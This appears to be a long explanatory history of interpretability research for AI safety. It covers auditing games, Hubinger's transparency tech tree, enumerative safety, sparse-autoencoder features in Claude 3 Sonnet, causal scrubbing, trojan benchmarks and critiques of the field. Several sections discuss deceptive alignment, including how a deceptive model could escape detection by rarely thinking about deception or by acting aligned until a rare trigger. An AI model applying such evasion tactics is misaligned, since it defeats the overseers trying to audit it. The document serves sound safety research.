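Hubinger wanted this because of deceptive alignment. He was very pessimistic about detecting a deceptive model after training, so he wanted developers to train models to be transparent, with help from automated overseers. The game would give researchers practice at finding failures when they can't produce the inputs that trigger them. But as in the Clarity team's version, the modified model itself hides nothing, so winning would be only partial evidence that the tools could handle deceptive alignment. Hubinger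 expected even losing to be useful, since it would show researchers a concrete kind of attack that they couldn't detect.

Proposals for automated auditing have since extended beyond deception. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that would let experts in other fields question a model's behaviour and order corrections without knowing how AI works internally.

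### How much funders cared about deception

Funders took up the argument, though it was only one of their reasons for funding interpretability. In October 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, invited researchers to apply for up to $1 million over two years in its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*. Open Philanthropy listed interpretability as one of four research directions, and its concerns included a model that behaves well throughout training so that developers will deploy it.

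Olah, who wrote the text on interpretability, divided safety problems into known ones, which developers can test for and probably fix, and unknown ones, which nobody thinks to test for. He added that even when developers anticipate a problem, they may not know whether training has done enough to prevent it. His extreme example was the "treacherous turn", in which a model deliberately behaves well only during training. Software engineers catch unanticipated faults partly by reading code, and he hoped people could learn to read networks the same way.

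As evidence that this could work, he cited an analysis of CLIP, a model that links images and text. Researchers had found neurons related to religion, mental health, pregnancy and other protected attributes that bias research seldom considered. The analysis shows that looking inside a model can reveal problems nobody was looking for, but CLIP was not concealing them.

Olah aspired to reverse engineer one modern network completely. The closest anyone had come was reverse engineering about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1. He also imagined a success for larger models, in which researchers find that 0.1% of a model handles all its social reasoning. Any attempt to mislead people would show up there, so an auditor could ignore the other 99.9%. This works only if the model cannot deceive people using its other parts.

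The main request tied interpretability more closely to models that pursue the wrong objective in new situations without deceiving anyone. So deception was central for Hubinger, while Open Philanthropy and Olah also had more general reasons. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, added other general reasons in a comment on Olah's text. He thought interpretability could provide compelling warnings about future risks and was reasonably likely to help in ways nobody could predict.

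Open Philanthropy published two different totals for the projects it recommended under the request. One version of its announcement gives $15.7 million. Another, *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, gives $14.5 million and dates the award to April 2022. The interpretability recipients included David Bau at Northeastern University and Roger Grosse at the University of Toronto.

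Research on deception still attracts funding. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for new methods to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour.

### The eight levels of the tech tree

Hubinger set out what interpretability tools would eventually have to do in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, published on 16 June 2022. A tech tree is a chart showing which advances depend on which earlier ones. He thought that, of the conditions for developing AI safely, transparency was the hardest to replace and the least likely to be met by default.

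The tree distinguishes *best-case* transparency, which explains a part of the model the researcher picked, from *worst-case* transparency, which settles whether a property exists anywhere in the model. It separates tools that explain a finished model from tools that explain how training produced it. The most demanding tools stay accurate even when developers train the model on the tools' results. The tree also distinguishes models that try to evade inspection from those that don't.

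| Level | What success would let researchers do | Help against deception |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain most of the important parts of a trained model | Might expose it by chance |
| 2 | Explain how those parts develop during training | No direct help |
| 3 | Train a model on what the tools report about its parts, without making the tools wrong | No direct help |
| 4 | Check a whole model for a property, if the model isn't evading the tools | None, because the tools may fail on a deceptive model |
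| 5 | Explain how such a property develops during training, under the same condition | None, for the same reason |
| 6 | Train a model to have or lack such a property, under the same condition | Could prevent it by ruling out something it requires |
| 7 | Check a whole model and its training even if the model is evading the tools | Detects it |
| 8 | Train on the tools' results even if the model is evading them | Removes it |

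Hubinger placed most of the field's progress at level 1. Work on circuits had shown what success looked like at that level, and he saw scale as the only real obstacle. For level 2, he pointed to Olsson and colleagues' finding that language models develop components for continuing repeated patterns during one distinct phase of training. He called progress on level 3 "essentially nonexistent". He knew of a few early efforts at level 4 and hoped auditing games would help there. He cited no results for levels 5 to 8.

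Levels 4 and 5 are circular, because a developer can trust the tools only if the model isn't deceptive, and the tools can't establish that. Level 6 might avoid the problem through what Hubinger called precursor checking. Before the model could become deceptive, developers would train it to lack something that deception requires, such as planning far ahead. This reuses the idea behind the 2020 myopia check, and it works only if deception does require the precursor. Hubinger noted that a model with a short planning horizon might still cooperate with future versions of itself and so act like one that plans further ahead.

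He expected level 7 to be harder than level 6 because the tools would have to withstand a deceptive model that may be at least as intelligent as a person, instead of withstanding training. Training is a simple process that changes weights in small steps, and researchers could study it. He acknowledged that training has some advantages over the model, including direct access to the weights and far more computing power, but guessed that the model would still be harder to handle.

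The ordering was Hubinger's own, and he expected parts of it to be wrong. If it is roughly right, a result at level 1 does little to detect deception, but work at the higher levels can't succeed without such results. He thought the lowest levels were probably the most important to work on at the time.

### Deception that leaves no active trace

Hubinger also argued that a deceptive model aware of transparency tools could make its deception harder to detect, even without knowing how its thoughts appear in its activations. It could follow a simple rule, such as not thinking about deception very often, or commit to acting as an aligned model would until something very strange happens, and only then reconsider.

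If an inspector records such a model's activations while it answers a thousand ordinary questions, the model may answer all of them as an honest model would, with no plan to deceive active. A perfect detector of active deception would correctly detect nothing. The commitment must still be stored somewhere, in the weights or in an external memory that the model can consult, but finding it means searching everything the model could do under any conditions. This is worst-case transparency, which is level 7 for a deceptive model.

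Hubinger compared the problem to beating a lie detector. He guessed that people could learn to think in ways that would fool any detector built with the neuroscience of the time. He said the comparison is imperfect because researchers have much better access to a network's neurons than to a person's. But a model might also have more control over its thinking than a person does, for instance by choosing what it writes to its memory.

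He replied that researchers could watch the model during training. A model that adopts such a rule might have to plan it at some point, and researchers who understood training well enough might always be able to see the planning. This gives them an earlier chance to catch the model, but it assumes that the planning happens during training and in a form their tools can recognise. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie used objections like these in a broader case against interpretability. Direct evidence came only after researchers began training "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that a trigger activates.

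## 2021 to 2024: the plan to identify every feature in a model

Researchers at Anthropic proposed enumerative safety, which in its full form means listing every feature a model represents. If they could do this, they could search the whole model for deception and make claims about everything it might do.

The company's interpretability work began in 2021, when Olah and his colleagues turned from image classifiers to language models. Amodei recalls that the vast majority of neurons in these models had no single clear meaning. The researchers still hoped for a full account of how the models work, and others in the field shared that hope. The April 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* defines mechanistic interpretability by its aim of completely specifying a network's computation, possibly in a form as explicit as pseudocode.

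### Claims about every input

Olah (2023) states the goal most plainly in *Interpretability Dreams*, an informal note published on 24 May. He wanted to be able to make claims like "a model will never lie". Such a claim covers all inputs, whereas machine learning results are normally averages over typical inputs. A model that lies once in ten million answers would do very well on average, but the claim would still be false.

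Nobody can establish the claim by trying inputs one at a time, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about $10^{470}$ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A list of a billion features is far shorter. Any input, however strange, has to affect the model's answer through what the model represents, so Olah thought that a complete set of features might cover all of the model's behaviour "in some sense".

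Elhage and colleagues had made the same argument in September 2022. They wanted to be able to make claims about every basic unit of the network's computation, which they called a "universal quantifier". They also hoped that identifying every unit would catch problems nobody had thought of, which a probe can't do.

An auditor with a complete list of the model's features could find the rifle rule from the Clarity team's auditing game without seeing a picture that triggers it. The list would include a feature for a dog and a cat together, and she would eventually reach it and see that it feeds the rifle output. An incomplete list might leave that feature out, in which case she might never find the alteration.

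The argument has gaps even if the list is complete. Features act in combination, and a billion features form about $5 \times 10^{17}$ pairs, so an auditor can't check every combination separately. She would also need a way to recognise a lie in terms of features and circuits. Olah thought the task might be slightly easier if only "deliberate" failures mattered, but he didn't know how to define deliberate. He called the whole idea vague and highly speculative, and said it had a significant chance of not working.

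### Why superposition blocks the list

In a network without superposition, researchers could list the features by listing the neurons, so a layer of 512 neurons would have at most 512 features. With superposition, nobody knows in advance how many features there are or which directions they lie along.

Elhage and colleagues point out that finding directions one at a time, removing each from the activations before looking for the next, could work without superposition but fails with it. In the toy case of car, dog and teapot, the three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane. If a researcher finds the car direction and removes it, only one line remains, with dog at $+0.87$ and teapot at $-0.87$. Once she finds and removes that line, there is nothing left to search. She has found two directions for three features, and the second matches neither dog nor teapot.

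Conversely, if researchers knew all the feature directions, they could very probably convert the activations into those of a larger network with one neuron per feature. Elhage and colleagues therefore called any method that lists all the features a "solution to superposition" and considered three approaches.

Developers could train models without superposition. This was easy in the toy networks, where a penalty on activations removed it but reduced accuracy. In a language model the drawback would probably be large, because so many features are rare. *Toy Models of Superposition* notes that language models know about people with only modest public presences, including several of the paper's own authors, who presumably come up far less than once in a million tokens. If each such person had a dedicated neuron, most of those neurons would be idle most of the time. The drawback might be smaller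 in a *mixture of experts*, a design that divides a network into blocks and runs only a few of them on any input, because idle neurons then use little computation.

Researchers could instead leave the model alone and work out the directions afterwards. This doesn't harm the model's performance, and Anthropic pursued it with sparse autoencoders. A hybrid approach would reduce superposition somewhat during training to make the remaining features easier to find.

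Elhage and colleagues thought all three approaches would be very difficult for modern language models. They were hopeful mainly because superposition in the toy networks appeared and disappeared abruptly as conditions changed, which suggested that developers might be able to eliminate it entirely. They also warned against settling for an explanation that works only on a narrow range of inputs.

Even if researchers solved superposition, they would have a list of features too long to read. Olah hoped the features would be organised, like the contents of a large database. Image networks contain families of curve detectors that differ only in orientation, and Anthropic had found language-model neurons that seemed to follow the pattern "word X in language Y". If features were organised this way, an auditor might be able to reason about a whole family at once.

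Another option was to have AI systems interpret the model. Olah said he would accept this if it was the best approach, but he preferred that people do the work themselves, because an auditor who relies on an AI system has to ask whether that system is trustworthy. He also thought that many ways around this problem would make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods, leaving it less useful as an independent check.

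### Anthropic's "big, risky bet"

Anthropic explained why it was willing to spend money on such a speculative plan in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on 8 March 2023. The company didn't claim to know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it described three kinds of scenario:

- In optimistic scenarios, existing training methods are already largely sufficient, and catastrophe from a safety failure is very unlikely.
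- In intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In pessimistic scenarios, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

In a public comment, Olah declined to give official probabilities, but thought his colleagues' views averaged out to a roughly even spread over the possibilities.

Interpretability's role depended on how hard safety turned out to be. Anthropic expected that in the easier intermediate cases it could make a lot of progress by improving its existing training methods. In what it called "medium-hard" cases, success at mechanistic interpretability seemed to be its most promising option. If safety was impossible, interpretability might provide evidence strong enough to persuade others to stop.

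Anthropic also wanted interpretability to help it find out which scenario it was in. If training methods improved, it expected its models to pass even very hard tests. Passing could mean that safety was easy, or that the models were deceptively aligned and behaving well only to pass. Anthropic thought that other approaches could hardly tell these cases apart, but that doing so with interpretability was "merely very difficult".

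Anthropic hoped to be able to show either that a model was only pretending to be safe or that safety had been easy to achieve. It compared this goal to a code review, which would either identify unsafe parts of a model or provide strong guarantees of safety. One confirmed deceptive mechanism would be enough to show that a model was pretending, but the guarantees required something like a complete list of the model's features, because every deceptive mechanism had to be ruled out.

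Anthropic called this "a big, risky bet". It cited encouraging but small-scale results: interpretable circuits in image models and small language models, and a mechanism that seemed to drive much of a language model's ability to learn from its prompt. It also said it would change direction if other work looked more promising.

### Nanda's 20 reasons

Most other arguments for interpretability at the time didn't need a complete list of features. In March 2022, Neel Nanda collected the arguments he had heard in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. He was then a researcher at Anthropic but stressed that the opinions were his own. The list's 20 entries fall into roughly five groups.

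| Where interpretability would help | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 4 | Show why a model gave a bad answer; look for real cases of feared problems |
| Inspection | 4 | Check for misalignment before release; train AI systems to interpret stronger ones |
| Training | 5 | Reward right answers only when the model has the right reasons; correct a model before it learns to deceive |
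| Institutions and norms | 5 | Let rival developers check each other's systems; give regulators a way to audit |
| Other | 2 | Learn from a model's knowledge without deploying it; trust that understanding will help somehow |

Only the strictest form of inspection, in which a developer must be confident that a model is safe before releasing it, comes close to requiring researchers to identify every feature. Nanda thought detecting deception would require much less, and that researchers might manage it by looking at random parts of the model. Whether this works depends on what share of the features the deception involves. A random sample of 500 features would almost certainly include a relevant one if deception involved one feature in every hundred, but would almost certainly include none if it involved ten in a billion.

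Nanda asked a small discussion group to rate the arguments. The group rated speeding up alignment research highest, followed by auditing for deception and then general auditing, which was the most controversial of the highly rated arguments. Nanda described the ratings as off-the-cuff and told readers not to take them seriously.

Rohin Shah explained his doubts about auditing in the comments on *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*. He argued that an audit changes nothing if it finds that a model is fine, and that if it finds the model would kill people, the developer will withhold it but a less careful developer will release a similar one. The audit could still help by persuading other developers and so giving people more time, but Shah thought this required too many things to go right. He preferred to use interpretability tools during training, where they might prevent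 deception.

This is a problem for enumerative safety too, because even a perfect list of features doesn't stop a competitor who doesn't use one. A year later Shah added that he had understated the value of auditing, because developers who know that a rival audits its models thoroughly may worry less about what it will release, and so feel less pressure to race.

Looking back on the list, Nanda still agreed with its main point, that interpretability could help in many ways. He preferred to keep several of them in mind rather than plan backwards from one specific and fragile theory.

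### The features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023 Anthropic got sparse autoencoders to work on a one-layer model, but a major concern was that the method wouldn't scale. On 21 May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported that it had worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

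Many of the features seemed to follow meaning more than wording. Some responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to pictures, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text. The researchers also tested whether the model used the features. One feature was active on code that adds numbers, even indirectly by calling another function. They gave Claude a function that multiplies 1 by 2 and forced the addition feature to five times its usual maximum. Claude answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returned the sum.

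Among the millions of features were some with an obvious bearing on safety. They concerned:

- security flaws and backdoors in code
- bias, from open slurs to subtler forms
- lying, deception and the pursuit of power, including treacherous turns
- flattery of users
- dangerous or criminal material, such as how to make biological weapons

Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to conclude much from the existence of these features. A model can represent the concept of lying without being capable of lying, and can be capable of lying without ever doing it. The researchers had found safety-relevant features in Claude, a commercial model, but had not shown whether it used them to deceive anyone.

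### How much of the model was missing

The plan also depended on finding every feature, and it was a discouraging sign that the largest autoencoder lacked features for 40% of London boroughs. To look for more gaps, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They fed each concept to the model, took the five most active features, and had Claude describe what each one responded to. A person then judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept.

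Larger autoencoders covered more concepts, and whether a concept was covered depended mainly on how often it appeared in the training text. Frequently mentioned chemical elements almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones didn't. As a rough rule, an autoencoder with $N$ working entries had an even chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less than once in $N$ tokens.

In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the entries were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. This left about 12 million working entries, so by the rule the autoencoder would tend to miss concepts that appear much less than once in 12 million tokens. To find a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, researchers would need roughly a billion working entries.

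The computation needed for training grows faster than the number of entries. A billion working entries is about 83 times as many as 12 million. If the data needed grows in proportion, as the researchers thought likely, and the share of dead entries stays the same, training would take about $83^2$, or nearly 7,000, times as much computation. Better training methods could reduce this, and Templeton and colleagues expected to be able to reduce the number of dead entries.

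Rare concepts matter a great deal in an audit because a deceptive model might wait for a signal that hardly ever appears in ordinary text. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text would be least likely to have a feature for that signal. The model can still represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a "large non-capital city" feature and an "in New York state" feature would identify together. A dangerous idea could likewise appear in the list of features only as several harmless ones.

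It is also unclear what a complete list of features would contain. The smallest autoencoder had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The additional features were more specific versions of the original, so a longer list doesn't necessarily cover more of what the model represents.

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq raised a deeper objection in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, arguing that the features a model computes with need not form a dictionary for its activations (a set of directions from which one can rebuild them). An autoencoder might learn a single entry for "red car", because its training favours fewer active entries, even if the model's later layers use the colour and the object separately. Such a dictionary could rebuild the activations perfectly and still misdescribe how the model works.

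### The 3 percent estimate

In April 2025 Amodei put rough numbers on the gap. He wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures the company had found at most about

$$\frac{30\ \text{million}}{1{,}000\ \text{million}} = 3\%$$

Even 3% may be too high. The 30 million seems to be the size of the largest autoencoder, including dead entries. Counting only the 12 million that worked gives 1.2%. The total of one billion is a guess, and if the true number were 10 billion, those 12 million would be about 0.1% of it.

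This is compatible with finding 60% of the boroughs, because people write about London boroughs fairly often and the autoencoder learned common concepts first. A small share of the features can therefore account for much of what a model does with ordinary text. But enumerative safety was supposed to cover every feature, and Amodei estimated that nearly all of them were still unidentified.

Segerie had already attacked the idea in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), and sparse autoencoders later gave disappointing results in practical tests. Amodei said in 2025 that work on finding more features was continuing, but that Anthropic had moved on to tracing circuits. He expected a model to contain millions of them. It is unclear whether any group in 2026 is still trying to list every feature of a large model.

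## 2022 to 2023: incomplete explanations and weak tools

Every plan to audit a model by its internals assumes that researchers can tell how much of its behaviour an explanation leaves out. In 2022 they had no standard way to measure this. To check a circuit, they usually removed the components they thought important and saw whether the model got worse, or removed the rest and saw whether it performed as well as before. Each team designed its own checks and judged the results itself.

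Redwood Research, for which Hubinger had written his auditing proposal, tried to measure how complete an explanation of a circuit is. Its *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a test meant to work for almost any such explanation, and well-known explanations did poorly on it.

### How causal scrubbing works

Take the car circuit in InceptionV1. Suppose a researcher believes that one component detects windows in the upper half of a picture, another detects wheels in the lower half, and a later one combines the two to recognise a car. She also believes that a component responding to colour plays no part. To test all this by causal scrubbing, she would:

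1. Draw the explanation as a diagram and match each part of it to a component of the network.
2. Pick a picture, say of a red car, and replace the window component's activations with those from another picture, chosen at random from the ones that also have windows in the upper half. She does the same for the wheel component, using a different picture with wheels in the lower half.
3. Replace the colour component's activations with those from any picture at all.
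4. Repeat this for many pictures and measure how well the network still recognises cars.

If she is right that the things she swapped make no difference, the network should do about as well as before. It will do worse if it was using colour after all. She can also explain how the window component works, but then she has to make similar swaps among that component's inputs. A more detailed explanation therefore allows more swaps and is more likely to fail.

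Redwood's researchers replaced a component's activations with ones from other inputs because setting them to zero can put a network into a state it never normally enters. That alone might make the network perform badly.

They measured performance by *loss*, the penalty a model receives in training when it gives the right answer a low probability. Their score, *loss recovered*, compares three losses:

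$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{broken}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{broken}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{intact}}$ is the loss of the normal model, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the swaps, and $L_{\text{broken}}$ is its loss when the researchers destroy the connection they want to explain. An explanation scores 100% if the model does as well after the swaps as before.

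### The result for induction heads

An attention head is a component that lets a language model fetch information from earlier in a text. *Induction heads* are attention heads that help the model continue repeated patterns. Suppose a text has already mentioned "Dursley", which the model reads as the pieces "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" comes up again, an induction head finds the piece that followed it last time, "ley", and raises the probability that it comes next.

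*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this account on a two-layer language model. On text where induction was likely to help, the model's loss was 0.160. When the researchers fed unrelated text to its two induction heads, the loss rose to 0.213, leaving a gap of 0.053 to explain.

In the standard account, an induction head searches for a match using only the current token. It recognises the match using only a first-layer head that looks one token back, and then copies only the token it finds there. Tested separately, these claims recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the gap. Together they recovered 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. The researchers then revised the account four times:

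| Explanation tested | Loss recovered | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% | 0.194 |
| Add the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% | 0.180 |
| Let the heads match on the last three tokens | 76% | 0.173 |
| Leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 91% | 0.165 |
| Replace most of that exemption with a specific claim about three of those heads | 86% | 0.167 |

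The last revision lowered the score, but the researchers preferred it because the previous version left important heads unexplained. A fifth revision reached 89%.

The 86% is a share only of what two heads contributed on selected text. Even in such a small model, the researchers did not reach an explanation that was fully specific or fully understandable to people. The low score for the standard account did not surprise specialists, though. Some of the researchers behind the original paper on induction heads guessed roughly the right figure when Redwood's researchers described the experiment to them.

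Redwood also tested its own explanation of a small model that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The full explanation recovered 72% of the loss, but the scrubbed model's loss was still 1.22. A program that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of balance, the true share in the data, would have had a loss of 0.573. The percentage was high because Redwood measured recovery against a baseline with shuffled answers, where the model's confidence produced a very large loss. Redwood's researchers pointed this out and still thought the explanation meaningful.

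A good score could mislead in other ways. If wheels and roads always appear together in the test pictures, causal scrubbing can't distinguish a wheel detector from a road detector. Redwood Research also warned that an explanation can score too well by omitting components that suppress a rule when it doesn't apply. The test covers only the data researchers give it, so an explanation that left out the rifle rule could still score 100% if the trigger never appeared in that data.

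### What a high percentage can leave out

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Redwood researchers behind causal scrubbing, doubted that even a score of 90% would be much use for a large model. He argued this in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 online dialogue with Oliver Habryka, his colleague Buck Shlegeris, and Neel Nanda, who was by then at Google DeepMind.

Most of a language model's advantage over crude guessing comes from simple things such as grammar and common phrases, which weak models also learn. If guessing by word frequency gives a loss of 5.00, an older model 2.06 and a newer one 2.00, the older model has "recovered" 98% of the newer model's advantage. An explanation of the newer model that recovers 95% would leave a loss of 2.15, worse than the older model's, and might leave out the abilities that make the newer model dangerous.

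Greenblatt estimated that an explanation accounting for less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance would perform no better than GPT-3.5, its predecessor, though he said he should double-check the figure. He put the necessary standard at about 99%. He preferred to judge an explanation by how much computation it would take to train a model that performed equally well, because a small improvement in loss can require much more training.

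*Dmitry's koan*, a later essay, makes a similar point with an even simpler explanation. Statistics on which words tend to follow the previous few words account for nearly all of the difference in loss between a large Llama model and a network with random weights, but they don't explain how the model writes a working program.

Nanda called Greenblatt's argument compelling but did not accept the 99% standard. He thought GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 mainly by getting something right in a few crucial places, and that explaining one of those places could be valuable even if it added little to the average. He also suspected that some of the missing performance came from the test itself, because swapping activations can disturb a model even when the explanation is right. But he conceded that listing all of a model's features to rule out deception would probably require something like 99.9%.

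His best example of a well-explained component was a head in GPT-2 Small that keeps the model from wrongly repeating words. The explanation recovered 77% of the head's effect on ordinary text, but a more specific version recovered only 30 to 40%. The Redwood side replied that the explanation was incomplete and that safety might require many nines of reliability.

Nanda's reply is little help to someone who wants to certify that a model has no flaw, because the flaw could be in whatever the explanation leaves out. John Wentworth, commenting on the dialogue between Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), suggested the intermediate goal of finding small sets of variables that almost completely determine some other part of the network. This would let researchers rule out other influences before they understood the mechanism. He thought this would also need high precision, and considered 99%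 a reasonable rule of thumb.

### Why Redwood stopped

Redwood had hoped that if a computer could score the explanations people proposed, it could also search for good ones, including some that no person would understand. Researchers might then compare the explanations for similar actions by a trusted weak model and an untrusted strong one, and use any differences to detect deceptive alignment.

The scores undermined this plan. A few months after publication, one of the Redwood researchers wrote in a comment, "I don't really know what those numbers mean," and said he had been wrong to think he did. He would have been inclined to call the explanations basically correct if they had scored 95%. At the scores Redwood was getting, he couldn't tell whether they were good enough for alignment or so incomplete that they were worthless. He wanted to find out by using the explanations for a task, such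 as constructing inputs that make a model fail.

In a later review, Shlegeris still thought loss recovered was the most reasonable measure available. He said the project's main contribution was its negative results, which led Redwood to abandon interpretability a few months later. He was glad of that, and wrote, "I wish we'd never bothered with trying to produce faithful explanations". He believed nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and he didn't expect anyone to.

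He acknowledged that the results had not persuaded many other researchers. He wrote that causal scrubbing was awkward to implement and made people's explanations look bad, so they had little incentive to use it. Another researcher replied that people had used it fairly successfully on small models, and that explanations of networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

There was little evidence from larger models. Variengien used causal scrubbing on a circuit he had helped find in GPT-2 Small. The circuit completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Shlegeris called the results mediocre. This explanation fell short, as earlier ones had, but that doesn't show that all future ones will.

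Redwood remained open to using models' internals. Shlegeris advised researchers to judge such methods by how well they performed a useful task, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work. Greenblatt still considered mechanistic interpretability a reasonable bet for some of the field's resources. Redwood turned mainly to AI control, the design of safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them.

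### Casper's test for tools

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, reached a similar view from an engineering perspective. In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts that began in February 2023, he argued that researchers too often judged their tools by whether the results looked plausible or by how the tools performed on toy problems. He wanted them to show that a tool helped people do something practical, such as finding a fault in a network, and did so better than the alternatives. An explanation that recovers 99% of the loss would fail this standard if a tester could have found the same fault with less effort by trying inputs.

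Casper and colleagues (2023) built such a test in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted 12 *trojans* in an image classifier, so they knew the test's right answers. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a chosen wrong answer whenever a trigger appears, much like the rifle rule in the Clarity team's auditing game. Each trigger was a small patch pasted onto the picture, a change in the picture's overall style, or an ordinary object in it.

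The researchers first tested 16 methods meant to highlight the parts of a picture responsible for a network's answer. The test was easy because the pictures already contained the trigger, but the methods still often failed to pick it out. A real auditor would have a harder task, since she wouldn't have such pictures unless she had already guessed the trigger.

The researchers then evaluated seven methods that generate pictures from the network itself, without examples of the trigger, and added two new variants of the one that did best. People looked at the generated pictures and tried to identify the trigger. In 2024 Casper helped run a competition on the same task. The entries set a new record, but the organisers concluded that helping people diagnose trojans reliably was still hard.

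None of these methods traced circuits, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about mechanistic interpretability. It shows that popular tools could produce convincing pictures and still miss a fault. Casper separately challenged mechanistic researchers to work out what two small networks were computing. Marius Hobbhahn and Stefan Heimersheim solved both challenges. According to a comment under Redwood Research's post, they confirmed their answers with tests in the style of causal scrubbing. Their success shows that circuit analysis can recover a hidden rule, at least in a network small enough to study closely.

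### Judging a young science by its uses

The usual reply to Casper and Shlegeris is that a young science shouldn't have to beat mature engineering methods yet. Nanda said in the dialogue that he wasn't sure a research direction needed a worked-out path to usefulness, if it looked promising and researchers would get some feedback from reality. Researchers had found induction heads and neurons that respond to French text, when they could have found that models were incomprehensible throughout. He took these findings as signs of real structure, though he agreed that the models were messy and that the work was not yet useful outside interpretability.

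The Redwood side accepted part of this. Greenblatt was willing to subsidise methods that couldn't compete yet, as a government might protect a new industry, as long as somebody eventually compared them with the alternatives. He and Shlegeris worried about research that had neither a practical measure of progress nor a clear argument that it would become useful. They thought finding some structure in a model was a low bar. A neuron that is active on French text may do something much more specific than detect French, and most of its value to the model could come from the part of its behaviour that nobody has explained.

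Later work supported both sides. Potts credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better *state space models*, which use a different architecture from most language models. So even an incomplete explanation had an engineering use, although it improved capabilities and not safety. On the other side, *Hypothesis testing the circuit hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) found that removing 20% of the connections from two published circuits had little effect on how well the circuits approximated the model, so many of those connections were unnecessary.

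OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) conceded that mechanistic interpretability had "so far been less immediately useful", but held that it could in principle explain a model more completely. OpenAI responded by training models to be easier to interpret. Nanda moved closer to his critics. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes how his team at Google DeepMind gave up its more ambitious reverse engineering for work it can check on measurable tasks. The same demand for measurable checks led several groups to run tests on language models with planted flaws from 2024 onwards.

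## 2023: the dispute over whether interpretability reduces AI risk

While Redwood and Casper doubted that interpretability tools worked well enough to be useful, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie doubted that even better tools would do much to reduce the risk from AI. On 17 August 2023, he published a post on the Alignment Forum in which he went through Nanda's 20 theories of impact and rejected most of them.

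Segerie taught AI safety courses. He had steered many students towards interpretability and regretted it by the time he wrote the post. He wrote that he had deliberately overstated his claims so that readers could dispute precise points, and many did. Around the end of 2024 he returned to the post and graded each claim.

### Whether other methods do each job better

Segerie's broadest claim was that almost anything people hoped to do with interpretability would probably go better without it. In 2023, people who audited language models did so by talking to them. Interpretability had not helped anyone find the prompts that got around GPT models' safeguards. The image generator Stable Diffusion blocked unwanted pictures by comparing a numerical summary of each one with a list of taboo concepts. Segerie found this method crude, but it was in use. If a laboratory ever announced that it had caught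 a GPT model deceiving people, he expected that it would have done so mostly through ordinary prompting.

Rohin Shah, by then at Google DeepMind, replied that he valued interpretability mainly because it might give other alignment methods new tools. In debate, for example, a model could challenge what its opponent was thinking about as well as what it said, though Shah wasn't sure how much this would add to cross-examination. Researchers might also learn to identify automatically what a model's answer depends on, then build a test that changes this but not the right answer. For the classifier that recognises fish by the anglers' fingers, such a test would be a photo of a fish with no hand in it.

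Shah's existing example was a Redwood project to build a classifier that never misses a description of an injury. Segerie had already cited the same project for his own side. Redwood gave testers a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier, so that they could rewrite a passage until the classifier missed the injury. After Redwood trained the classifier on the failures they found, testers using the tool needed 26 minutes to find another, compared with 13 before. Even this simple look inside the classifier helped testers find failures, but training on those failures did not make it hard to fool.

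Later evidence has mostly supported Segerie here. In his review he still couldn't name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a practical goal outside toy problems. He mentioned one possible exception, a company's claim that steering with a sparse autoencoder controlled a model better than prompting did for prompts longer than 10,000 tokens. In August 2025 Potts credited most gains in safety to behavioural tests, adjustments to training and sound software design. He wrote that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to expose its weaknesses. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expected behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rose.

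*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to critics comparing interpretability results with those of methods that don't require the extra work of examining a model's internals. Under that comparison, only work that beats the alternatives continues, and it may not be the work that produces the most understanding. This is a fair complaint about how to fund a science, but a developer choosing a safeguard for a model it is about to release still has to make the comparison.

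### Deception

Segerie thought that most people did interpretability to detect deception, and that detecting it was out of reach. He judged that the field had reached the second of the eight levels in Hubinger's tech tree, and that detecting a deceptive model required the seventh.

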